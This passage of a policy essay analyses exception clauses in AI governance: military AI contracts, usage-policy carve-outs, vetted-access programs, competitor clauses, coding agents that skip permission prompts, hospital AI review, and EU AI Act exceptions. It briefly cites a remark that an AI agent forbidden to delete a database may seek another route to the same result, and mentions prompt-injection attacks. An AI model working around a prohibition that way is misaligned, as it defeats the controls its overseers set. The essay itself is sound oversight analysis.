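OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, hours after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's stand (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). The contract permits use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

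OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* relies on technical safeguards for much of its protection. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices that might become part of an autonomous weapon, and OpenAI operates and updates the safety software around them. OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its "red lines", which include a ban on mass domestic surveillance.

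If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company can check use in a way that Anthropic could not. But software limits can loosen without any change to the contract. The Intercept (2026) obtained documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". A low refusal rate may just mean the model stops rejecting harmless requests. To find out, someone would have to look at the requests it used to refuse.

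After public criticism, OpenAI revised the deal on March 2 to say that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what "intentionally" means for Americans whose data is part of a larger collection. Suppose an analyst uses the system to search ten million purchased location records for foreign agents, and 200,000 of the records belong to Americans. The analyst could honestly say that none of those Americans was a target, even though the system searched their records.

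According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI also said defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. An auditor should therefore ask about new contracts as well as changes to the existing one.

Google's published principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons until the company removed it in February 2025. DW reported that Google and six other companies, including OpenAI, agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

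A permission for "all lawful" uses also widens whenever the law allows more. If Congress passed a law allowing more surveillance, or government lawyers read an existing one more broadly, the military could do more under the same contract. Department policy offers only limited protection, because the department can rewrite it. Liang took Hegseth's January order to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints, and Trump has since ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

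### Widened exceptions and replaced rules

OpenAI and Meta once prohibited military use of their models, but by November 2024 both were pursuing such work, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI removed the ban from its usage policy, and Google later removed its weapons pledge. Meta kept the ban in its Llama policy but made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

Anthropic also uses an exception, which has widened as its contracts permitted more and more while its public bans stayed in place. This may have been the more careful approach, since it kept the bans for everyone else. But the change is also harder to notice, because someone who reads the ban on battlefield management could easily assume that it applies to armies.

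Anthropic has also replaced some rules openly. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that the company was ending a blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content, which users said had blocked policy research and civic education. The narrower rule bans deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter targeting.

The rule on police work is harder to classify. In 2024 Anthropic banned every official law enforcement use except back-office tasks and some data analysis, such as searches for missing persons. Anthropic said in its 2025 update that the new wording was clearer and did not change what was allowed. But the policy now in force lists what police may not do, such as using Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, and permits much of the rest. Reconstructing a traffic accident from measurements is on neither the 2024 list of exceptions nor the current list of bans, so it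 was probably forbidden in 2024 and is probably allowed today.

The new wording often permits uses that the drafters had not thought of, which the old wording forbade. The present list of bans is long, so the practical difference may be small, but an auditor should still check whether the policy permits or forbids unlisted uses by default.

### Human review and favorable decisions

Anthropic's usage policy has a base rule, much like the invented hospital's, that a qualified person must review Claude's recommendations in areas such as medicine, credit and employment before anyone relies on them. The 2025 update said the rule applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses, but the current policy applies it to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation.

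One exemption lets software make some decisions without a human check if they are "wholly favorable" to the individual and the law permits it. The software may pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a public benefit. A partial approval or a reduced amount does not qualify.

This trigger is well drafted because anyone can check from the file whether it was met, without judging whether a case was urgent or a colleague was really unavailable. But the exemption can still grow, because the software's settings determine how many decisions are favorable. If an insurer receives 1,000 claims and the software approves 700 in full, people review the other 300. If the insurer adjusts the software to approve 900, people review only 100, and every unreviewed decision still meets the trigger.

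An insurer that overpays loses its own money, so it has a reason to be careful. An agency under pressure to clear a backlog of benefit claims may worry less about overpaying. People will rarely complain about a payment they should not have received, so the agency would need to check a sample of approvals itself.

If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, the policy also requires the equipment to stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. An army that lets drones finish an attack alone after losing contact takes the opposite approach. A factory can usually accept this rule because, unlike an army, it doesn't have an enemy trying to jam its network. The policy also requires that someone be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time.

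### Vetted users in cybersecurity and biology

Security researchers look for the same flaws as criminals, and vaccine researchers study dangerous viruses, so safeguards that block everything suspicious will block some useful work. Anthropic acknowledges in its usage policy that a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation. Users in certain fields may apply for "adjusted safeguards" through its Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program.

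Admission to one of these programs is a waiver that covers a user rather than a single case. The underlying prohibitions still apply. An approved biologist still may not design a biological weapon, though the software may block fewer of the requests that could lead to one. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on the biologist's honesty and on whether Anthropic notices dishonesty.

The route to special access has become more formal. The 2024 policy banned users from bypassing Claude's restrictions without "an authorized use-case approved by Anthropic", but named no program for granting approval. The current policy names two, each with its own eligibility criteria. It also states that security testing with the system owner's authorization is not a violation, so some researchers don't need a waiver.

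Anthropic has also restricted entire models to particular uses. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, a plan to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The company later extended access to government partners, even while the Pentagon was defending the supply chain designation in court.

The usage policy does not state the eligibility criteria, the number of users admitted or how long admission lasts. The number matters because a fixed standard of vetting lets in more bad actors as applications rise. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 intends harm and the vetting catches 90% of them. With 1,000 applicants, there is about a 10% chance that the program admits anyone dangerous. With 50,000, it would admit five on average.

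That calculation leaves out the flaws that honest researchers may find before attackers exploit them, and the possibility that a determined criminal might just use another company's model. But a count of approved accounts would understate the exposure if a few accounts make most of the requests, or if criminals steal them. A company should know what share of sensitive requests it handles under adjusted safeguards, as well as how many users it has approved.

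### If a competitor drops a safeguard

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks that promise certain safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. These frameworks can include an exception for competition. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on such a clause should check the current version.

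Such a clause assumes that a safeguard achieves less once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival, a strict company loses customers and may prevent little harm. This reasoning holds only if the rival's system is a real substitute. If the company's own model is cheaper, more capable or easier to use, loosening its safeguards could still add many attackers.

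OpenAI attached conditions to its 2025 clause. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the clause much better than one that only cites competition, but OpenAI would still decide for itself whether it had met them, and it may know little about safeguards that a rival has not published.

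When one company loosens a safeguard under a competitor clause, it can also trigger other companies' clauses. Suppose five companies have such a clause, and each has a 10% chance of dropping a safeguard in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one drops a safeguard is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the others may then loosen theirs. Requiring them to stay more protective than the rival limits how much they can loosen their safeguards, but still allows some loosening.

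The table compares this clause with Anthropic's exceptions for governments and vetted users. In each case, the company that gains business from the exception also decides whether to grant it.

| Part | Government contracts (Anthropic) | Vetted access (Anthropic) | Competitor clause (OpenAI, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate | The user meets the program's criteria | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
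| Who may invoke it | Anthropic, by agreement with the customer | Anthropic, after the user applies | OpenAI |
| Scope | No outer limit in the policy | Real-time safeguards in selected fields | The framework's safeguards, which must remain more protective |
| Duration | Not stated in the policy | Not stated in the policy | Not stated |
| Record | Not stated in the policy | Not stated in the policy | A public acknowledgment |

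### Coding agents that stop asking

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. The original base rule was that the agent asks for permission before doing anything that could cause damage. Anthropic's Claude Code has long had a setting that turns these requests off. The setting's name includes the word "dangerously", so the company evidently did not intend it for routine use.

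As an exception clause, the setting has almost no conditions. Nothing has to trigger it, the user needs nobody's agreement, and it lifts the approval requirement for the whole session. It begins as an override but becomes an exemption for a user who never turns it off. Users have an obvious reason to turn it on, because an agent that waits for permission gets nothing done while they are away. It works like the "no human available" exception, except that the user decides when to be unavailable.

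Skipping approval fits Rehberger's December 2025 warning that companies stop checking a model's actions because nothing has gone wrong so far. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, worries that few people will care about attacks through hidden instructions until one causes a loss large enough to make headlines.

The warning applies more to some users than to others. Someone who runs an agent on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data risks little by skipping approval. Skipping it on a computer connected to a company's live database could cause serious damage. A rule about automatic approval should therefore depend on what the agent can reach. The user's experience with the tool is a weak substitute, because a hundred sessions without trouble on the isolated machine are almost no evidence that the agent is safe to run unapproved on the database.

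### Amazon's case against constant approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks human approval is overrated. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he says people who approve an agent's actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but eventually miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

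If Brandwine is right, turning approval off gives up less protection than it seems to, because the approval requirement had already weakened in practice. A user who clicks "approve" without reading is effectively using the exception, but a company that counts only sessions with approval switched off will miss that user.

A high approval rate can also come from people who read every request carefully. If 998 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them. To find out whether people are still reading, a company would have to check what they do with the two requests they should reject.

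Amazon instead makes someone responsible for the whole process. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is answerable. Amazon also prohibits certain destructive actions outright, caps each agent's privileges, and generates narrower permissions for each task.

Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof. An agent forbidden to delete a database may look for another way to get the same result. In Brandwine's experience, explaining why the action is forbidden works much better than just forbidding it. Holding an engineer responsible may make them more careful next time, but it does not bring back a deleted database. Brandwine relies on experience and analogy rather than measurements, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision.

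Other companies are moving in a similar direction. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, describes a cybersecurity defense that AI leads and people oversee. IBM warns that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". The term fits when a company asks someone to approve hundreds of actions a day, then blames that person if one goes wrong.

A company can let automatic rules approve an agent's routine requests and have a person review only the rest. Suppose an engineer's agent makes 2,000 requests a month, two of them dangerous. If the engineer reviews every request, an alert one who catches 90% of dangerous requests lets through 0.2 a month on average, while a tired one who catches 30% lets through 1.4. Now suppose automatic rules approve 1,900 requests as routine and send the engineer the other 100. If the rules wrongly approve one dangerous request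 in ten, and the engineer catches 80% of the remaining dangerous ones, about 0.56 get through. That is more than an engineer who never tires would let through, but far fewer than the 1.4 a tired one would miss or the two that would get through with no review or rules.

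## Deciding whether to allow an exception and wording its trigger

Many of the clauses in hospitals, armed forces and AI companies let people who benefit from the exception decide when it applies. Someone drafting a new clause can do better, starting with whether to allow an exception at all. If so, the trigger can be either a closed list of qualifying cases or an open standard, such as "urgent need", which people interpret as cases come up.

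### No exception, a closed list or an open standard

Frederick Schauer's "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991) argues that an exception is logically no different from a limit built into the rule itself. For example, "A radiologist reads every scan, except when none is reachable" requires the same thing as "a radiologist reads every scan taken while one is reachable". But the first wording is much better for an auditor, who can count how often the exception is invoked. Under the second, an unread scan falls outside the rule, like the AI tools that US agencies reclassified as "not high-impact".

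The choice between a list and a standard is partly about when to do the work. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) describes a rule as a command whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterward. A rule usually takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use because everyone who applies or reviews it has to interpret it.

Suppose a committee needs 40 hours to draft a closed list and five to draft an open standard, but each use of the standard takes users and reviewers an extra half hour. The list makes up for its longer drafting time after 70 uses. The hypothetical hospital, which expects 20 uses a month, would reach that point in under four months. A defense ministry that grants one waiver a year would need 70 years, so it has less reason to write a detailed list, unless mistakes would be very serious.

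Mistakes in applying an exception usually matter more than the time spent drafting it. In about 20 of the hospital's 2,000 out-of-hours scans a month, staff can't reach either radiologist. The table assumes that a closed list covers 16 of these and wrongly lets through 10 ordinary scans. It assumes that an open standard covers all 20, but that staff also apply it to 5% of the other 1,980.

| | Genuine cases missed | Ordinary scans released without a radiologist |
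|---|---|---|
| No exception | 20 | 0 |
| Closed list | 4 | 10 |
| Open standard | 0 | 99 |

The standard produces far more wrong releases than right ones, even though staff misapply it only one time in 20, because ordinary scans far outnumber genuine cases. It is still the best choice if missing a genuine case does more than about 22 times as much harm as a wrong release. If misuse grows to 10%, that threshold rises to 47. Having no exception is best only if a missed case does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a wrong release.

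A drafter should first check whether the organization could meet the base rule without an exception. A third on-call radiologist, as easy to reach as the others and independent of them, would cut the number of genuine cases from 20 a month to two. The hospital might then decide to accept two delayed reports a month rather than allow an exception that could spread. The argument against allowing no exception is that staff may break the rule in a real emergency and hide it.

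A closed list of exceptions will also miss some cases. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can list every exception to a legal rule. If Hart is right, the list needs a narrow way to handle unforeseen cases, such as a waiver from a named senior person for a single case.

Each waiver can then show what the list left out. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a rule is separately from when the detail is added. An organization can therefore start with a short list and add to it as it learns. But it should add a case only after someone has decided that the case belongs there, so that a doubtful waiver granted in a hurry doesn't become a permanent part of the policy.

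### Sensitive flights without a position broadcast

On January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out, a signal that gives an aircraft's position. Since 2020, aircraft in the airspace around the busiest US airports have had to transmit it, but federal regulations exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions.

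The word "sensitive" is vague, and the helicopter's brigade interpreted it broadly. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the brigade counted local orientation flights as sensitive, along with training flown to mission sites or along mission routes. The helicopter was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight, which qualified as training to mission sites.

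The brigade's definition was clear, since anyone could check which route a helicopter had flown, but it was too wide for its purpose of keeping broadcasts from compromising security. There is some reason for not broadcasting in training, because repeated flights could reveal where the helicopters would go in a crisis. But that reason hardly applies to every part of every practice flight, and part of this flight followed routes on a public chart.

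The available records suggest that flying without transmitting ADS-B was routine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no ADS-B data from the helicopter for the previous 730 days. McKenny (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that seven other Black Hawks in the battalion had not transmitted since 2023 either.

However, these records do not measure how often crews used the exemption, because the helicopters' transponders had incorrect settings. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched to a mode that should have turned the broadcast on, probably to be more visible near the airport, but the helicopter still did not broadcast. The error on this helicopter probably dated from the transponder's installation in April 2023, and the Army had no regular check that would have found it. The exemption may have helped to hide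 the fault, because nobody would be surprised by a missing broadcast from a helicopter that was allowed not to broadcast.

The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar was still tracking the helicopter, and the airliner had no equipment to receive ADS-B signals from other aircraft. But when investigators simulated an airliner with ADS-B-based alerts, they found that its crew would have been warned 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the real crew was. An exemption from broadcasting will therefore matter more as more aircraft carry receivers.

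In April 2025 the Army ordered a check of its aircraft's transponders. The NTSB recommended repeating such checks at least once a year and letting crews turn the broadcast on during a flight. The brigade had forbidden crews to change modes in the air. Its commander defended the ban by saying that changing modes took too much attention away from flying. According to the helicopter's manual, the change takes two button pushes. In January 2026 the NTSB was still evaluating the Army's response on regular checks. The Senate also passed a bill to tighten the use of ADS-B near Washington, according to Particle News' *NTSB Final Report Cites FAA Route Design, ATC Failures and Army Lapses*.

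A narrower trigger would have covered only the part of a flight when broadcasting could reveal something secret. It would also have required the crew to resume broadcasting afterward, giving someone a reason to check that the equipment worked.

### What counts as imminent

A trigger can also widen while its wording stays the same. The Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011) considers when the United States could lawfully kill an American abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an associated force. A well-informed, high-level official had to determine that the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack. Capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the law of war.

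The public learned of this reasoning after NBC News obtained a copy of the Department of Justice white paper in February 2013. The department soon released a nearly identical version marked as a draft from November 2011 (Crook, 2013, *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis*).

The Department of Justice wrote that officials could consider a threat imminent without "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate future, although most people would take "imminent" to mean that an attack was about to happen. It was enough, for example, that an operational leader was personally and continually involved in planning attacks. The person's role in al-Qaeda's continuing campaign would also support a finding of imminence if they had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat and no evidence suggested that they had given those activities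 up.

The department had serious reasons for what it called a "broader concept of imminence". Officials might not know about every plot, and a plotter could disappear before the attack. If officials waited until preparations were complete, they might have no time to stop the attack, or might be able to stop it only in a way that put more civilians at risk.

But this reading turned a trigger about an event into one about a person's role. The emergency created by an attack passes, while someone can remain a leader for years. The reading also makes a lack of evidence that the person has stopped count in favor of using force. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that the government was claiming this authority even over threats that were not imminent. The department also saw no appropriate court to evaluate the constitutional questions, so the officials who wanted to act would also decide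 whether they were allowed to.

If the government needed authority over continuing threats, its lawyers could have dropped "imminent" and listed the facts an official must establish and a date for deciding again. Readers would then have known how much the exception covered. A company would face the same problem if it let its AI agent shut down customers' servers to stop an "imminent" cyberattack. Someone is always planning a cyberattack, so the security team could argue that the trigger was always met.

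### When the organization controls the staffing

The trigger "no human available" can fail to keep an exception narrow even if everyone agrees on what it means. At the invented hospital, leaving one on-call post empty is enough to raise the number of qualifying scans from 20 a month to 200, even if the night staff follow the clause perfectly. The manager who left the post empty saved the hospital a salary and may never have read the clause.

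People may also accept a shortage as an explanation without checking, because shortages are so familiar. On the night of the Washington collision, one controller in the airport tower was handling both airplanes and helicopters, two jobs that are normally separate for part of the day. The tower had fewer staff than its target, but Homendy (2026) testified in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that enough controllers were present to do the jobs separately. The supervisor had discretion to combine the jobs and had left them combined.

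About 90 seconds before the collision, a single controller was responsible for seven airplanes and five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that, given the traffic, separate controllers should have handled the airplanes and the helicopters, though some controllers preferred to combine the jobs because they then had less to coordinate. Investigators could not determine why someone had combined the jobs earlier that day. In June 2024, the tower had stopped requiring staff to record the reason.

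A drafter can reduce this weakness by writing a minimum staffing level into the clause. The hospital's exception might apply only if at least two radiologists were scheduled for that night, so that an unexpected absence could still trigger it but an unfilled post could not. The minimum has to be a number, because the level considered "normal staffing" would drop as the number of staff dropped.

The other remedy is a monthly cap on uses of the exception, which forces a review. A hospital that expects 20 uses a month might set the cap at 30. If the uses were independent, the total would exceed 30 by chance in about 1.3% of months, or about once in six years. If one radiologist were gone, the hospital would reach 30 on about the fifth day.

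Real absences come in clusters, so the hospital should measure the variation before setting a cap. It should also keep the exception in force during the review, because the 31st patient needs a report as much as the 30th did, and staff will be tempted to ignore a clause that stops working in the middle of a crisis. However, managers may treat the cap as an allowance and stop asking questions about any total below 30.

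### Testing a trigger before using it

A trigger should refer to facts that a second person could observe, such as "neither radiologist answered three calls", rather than to a judgment such as "the situation was urgent". A drafter can test the wording by giving ten invented cases to several night staff and asking each of them separately which ones qualify. If they disagree about four of the ten, staff will have the same disagreements at night with real patients.

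The brigade's definition of a sensitive flight would have done well on that test, so the ten cases should include some that clearly should not qualify for the exception. If an annual pilot evaluation counts as a sensitive flight, the wording is clear but too broad.

The evidence should also come from a source that the person using the exception does not control. A night manager's note that "nobody picked up" is weaker evidence than a record from the phone system. Independent evidence is useful only if someone looks at it. The FAA's data on the silent helicopters came from outside the Army, and anyone who had compared the data with the flight schedule before the accident could have spotted the problem.

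Examples of cases that do not qualify are often more useful than examples that do, because staff learn little about where the limit is from an obvious emergency. The best examples are cases where staff would be tempted to use the exception, such as when a radiologist answers but has 15 scans waiting. Written examples also give reviewers a fixed point of comparison. This matters because people's idea of a category can shift when the cases they see change, as experiments by Levari and colleagues showed.

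An exception clause should state what the system does if nobody can tell whether the trigger has been met, much as the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons set a default for lost communications.

Refusing an exception can be riskier than allowing it. If wrongly refusing does harm *H* and wrongly allowing does harm *h*, the system should allow the exception only when the chance that the trigger has been met is above *h*/(*H* + *h*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly refusing does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 10%, and the system should usually go ahead. These harms are hard to estimate, but a committee that tries will at least discover whether its members disagree about the facts or about which mistake is worse. The committee should make these estimates when it writes the clause, rather than leave the choice to a programmer.

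### A poor clause rewritten

A hospital's first draft might look like this:

> In an emergency, or when no radiologist is available, the AI system may issue reports without radiologist review where appropriate.

The following version is longer, but staff would need only the first three items on an ordinary night.

> The AI system may release a chest X-ray report that no radiologist has read only if two radiologists are on that night's on-call roster, the phone system has called each of them at least three times over 60 minutes, and neither has answered. A radiologist who answers counts as available, even if busy, and so does one whom nobody called because of the hour. If the call record is missing or incomplete, the AI system holds the report and the phone system keeps calling. The treating doctor may look at the image in the meantime. If a post on the roster is empty, the hospital books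 an outside radiologist, and this clause does not apply until someone fills the post. The night manager confirms each release. The report states that no radiologist has read the scan, and a radiologist reads it by noon the next day. If the system releases more than 30 reports under this clause in a calendar month, the medical director reviews the cause within seven days, and the clause stays in force during the review. This clause ends after six months unless the medical board renews it.

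The new version drops "in an emergency" because an emergency is a reason to get a report quickly but does not by itself prevent a radiologist from reading the scan. Without the phrase, the clause would not cover a train crash in which both radiologists answered but could not keep up. A hospital that wants to cover this should write a separate trigger with its own number, such as 40 scans waiting, rather than bring back a word that could apply every night.

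The revised trigger replaces "no radiologist is available" with a set of calls that the phone system makes and records, so night staff cannot shorten the wait on a busy shift. It also drops "where appropriate", which gives staff no test to apply and reviewers no way to show that staff were wrong, even though it sounds like an extra safeguard.

The second item rules out the interpretations that tired staff are most likely to adopt. Because it counts a busy radiologist as available, some patients will wait, as they would on any busy night. The third item makes the system hold a report unless it can show that the calls took place. For a patient who may be in immediate danger, the hospital could reasonably choose to release the report by default, with a clear warning on it.

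The fourth item sets the minimum staffing level and is probably the hardest for a hospital to accept. The outside radiologist must be booked in advance, so they can fill a known gap in the roster but can't help when two people unexpectedly fail to answer. If someone calls in sick an hour before the shift, the exception is unavailable that night. The hospital takes about 67 out-of-hours scans a night, and with one radiologist who is unreachable 10% of the time, about seven would wait on average. The hospital could waive the minimum for one night in cases of sudden illness, but it would then have to monitor how often people used the waiver.

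The fifth item puts a named person in charge of each release and warns the treating doctor, who might otherwise assume that a radiologist had seen the scan. The next-day reading also gives the hospital a chance to find the AI's mistakes. The end date forces the board to decide again, so the exception cannot continue just because everyone has forgotten it.

The cap in the sixth item covers a case that the minimum staffing level misses. A hospital could meet the minimum by listing two radiologists on the roster, even if one of them never answers the phone. About 200 scans a month would then qualify for the exception, as many as if the post were empty. Under the cap, the medical director would have to start asking why within the first week.

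## Setting who may invoke an exception, what it costs and when it ends

Even with a precise trigger, people will use an exception in doubtful cases if it saves them trouble and places no burden on them. The rewritten hospital clause imposes some burdens, since the night manager must confirm each release and a radiologist must read the scan by noon. A drafter still has to decide how heavy such burdens should be, who should control the exception, and when it should end.

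### What using an exception should cost

Economists have worked on this problem for central banks and trade agreements. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Inflation stays low on average, but the banker responds too little to severe economic shocks. Lohmann proposes letting the government dismiss the banker at some cost to itself.

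Suppose dismissing the banker would cause the government 10 units of political trouble. In a mild recession, looser policy would be worth 3 units to the government, so it leaves the banker alone. In a severe recession, looser policy would be worth 25. A banker who wants to keep the job then loosens policy until the government would gain no more than 10 from a dismissal, which gives the government much of what it wanted without dismissing anyone.

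An override can therefore change behavior even if nobody uses it. A company's safety officer might approve doubtful requests because the chief executive could overrule a refusal, and the company's log would show no overrides.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model the escape clauses that let a country temporarily suspend a trade concession. Leaders cannot foresee how hard their own industries will press for protection. When the pressure becomes intense, a government in the model can raise its trade barriers, accept a penalty and return to the agreement in the next period without retaliation from its partner. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause repeatedly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they abandon the agreement when the pressure is severe. Governments that bargain over the penalty in advance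 settle on a moderate one.

This is a theory about two identical countries, not a measurement. But anyone who can invoke an exception faces the same central choice, and will invoke it if the benefit *B* exceeds the cost *c*.

If an exception takes *c* minutes to invoke and the time it saves is spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes, it is worth invoking in a share 1 − *c*/60 of cases. That share is 92% when invoking it takes 5 minutes and 8% when it takes 55 minutes.

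The amount of staff time required to invoke an exception should depend on the harm that each use does to other people. Suppose releasing an unread scan does harm equivalent to 20 minutes of staff time. Requiring 20 minutes to invoke the exception would then deter exactly the uses that do more harm than good. If it took only 5 minutes, staff would also invoke it in the 25% of cases that save between 5 and 20 minutes, for an average loss of about 2 minutes over all cases. If it took 55 minutes, staff would not invoke it in the 58% of cases that save between 20 and 55 minutes, and the average loss would be about 10 minutes. In this example, requiring too much time is the worse mistake, even before counting the staff who would find a workaround that leaves no record.

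Night staff usually know better than a reviewer how much using the exception would help. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study a similar problem, in which governments have private information about the political pressure they face. If invoking the exception has a cost, people who expect little benefit will hold back, and a reviewer doesn't have to estimate the benefit.

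The burden of an exception has to fall on whoever gains from it. If the emergency department gets its reports sooner but radiology does all the paperwork, the paperwork deters nobody in the emergency department. Where possible, the burden should also do some good. Under the main escape clause in world trade rules, for example, a country must negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurts or face equivalent retaliation. Similarly, a 20-minute reading by a radiologist the next day protects the patient in a way that a 20-minute form does not.

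Written justifications also take much less time now, because a language model can draft one in seconds. If a form that once took 15 minutes now takes one minute, the share of cases in the example where the exception is worth invoking rises from 75% to 98%, even though nobody has changed the clause. A short conversation with the reviewer is harder to automate than a form.

### Paying afterward

Any work required for invoking an exception should be due the next day, because requiring it beforehand delays the response to real emergencies. A doctor with a patient who may have a collapsed lung should not spend 20 minutes on a form first. Staff will still take the work into account when deciding whether to invoke the exception if they know it is coming.

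Users will give less weight to the time a review takes if reviews are rare. If the hospital reviews one use in ten and each review takes 30 minutes of the user's time, the average is only 3 minutes per use, and invoking the exception is still worthwhile in 95% of cases. For the average to match a guaranteed 20 minutes per use, each review would have to take 200 minutes, which nobody would accept. The hospital expects only about 20 uses a month, so it could review them all.

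A burden that depends on the reviewer's finding works better than one that is the same for every use. Suppose every use requires a 5-minute note, and the user must attend an hour-long meeting if the reviewer finds that the trigger was not met. Someone with a clear case, who sees a 5% chance of that finding, expects to spend 8 minutes on average, while someone with a doubtful case, who sees a 50% chance, expects to spend 35. The penalty should be no harsher than the meeting, because staff who fear losing their jobs have a strong reason to write misleading notes.

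Reviewing an exception only after its use works poorly for actions that nobody can reverse. A radiologist can correct a report the next morning, but a reviewer cannot undo a drone strike or restore a deleted database that had no backup. For those actions, fast approval beforehand is usually worth some delay, and the organization should keep an approver on call.

### Live facial recognition in the EU

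The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding must authorize each use beforehand. In a "duly justified situation of urgency", police may start without authorization if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours, according to the text of Article 5 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

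If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs, according to the compliance firm Prighter's copy of the article. This penalty is clever because it removes the benefit of a bad use and barely affects a good one. If the results are worth 60 units to the police, their expected value is 57 when approval is 95% likely and 12 when it is 20% likely.

Deletion cannot undo everything, though. Officers will still remember whom they saw, and if they find and arrest someone within ten minutes, they will have had most of the benefit before anyone reviews the request.

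Many events that police might want to scan, such as a three-hour demonstration, would be over well before the 24-hour deadline. The European Commission's *Recital 35* reduces this problem by stating that police should explain why they could not ask earlier, which would be hard to do for a march announced two weeks ahead. It also states that urgent use should stay at "the absolute minimum necessary". But a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and creates no duty by itself, so anyone copying this design should put the requirement to explain in the rule itself.

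This part of the Act has applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the same July amendment that widened the exception for sensitive data, added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change the 24-hour rule. National law sets the detailed procedure, so an auditor also has to check the rules of the country concerned.

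### An exception that took effect before its base rule

Article 46 of the AI Act allows a national regulator to permit the use of a specific high-risk system before it has passed its conformity assessment. The regulator must have exceptional reasons concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts "for a limited period" while the assessment continues, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 46*.

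It makes sense for an exception to end when a task is finished if whoever benefits from the exception cannot delay the task. Here, the company that wants to sell the system supplies much of what the assessment needs, so it could cause delays. The article requires the assessment to finish "without undue delay" but sets no maximum. A drafter could add a time limit, such as six months, after which the permission ends even if the assessment is incomplete.

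The urgent version for police and civil protection authorities is looser than the rule for live facial recognition, because it has no 24-hour limit.

According to the *Article 46* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article took effect on August 2, 2026. The July amendment did not change that date, but it did postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exception is therefore in force while companies still have few duties to be exempted from. If a regulator reports no Article 46 permissions for 2026, readers cannot infer from that how often companies will want them later.

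The amendment also clarified a much larger exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. According to the European Union, this covers later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before then. A company could sell one unit in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones for years without asking a regulator. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

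The exemption has a fair purpose, since companies need to know which rules apply to a product they have already designed. But it also rewards them for putting off design changes, some of which might have made the system safer.

### Waivers for high-impact AI in US agencies

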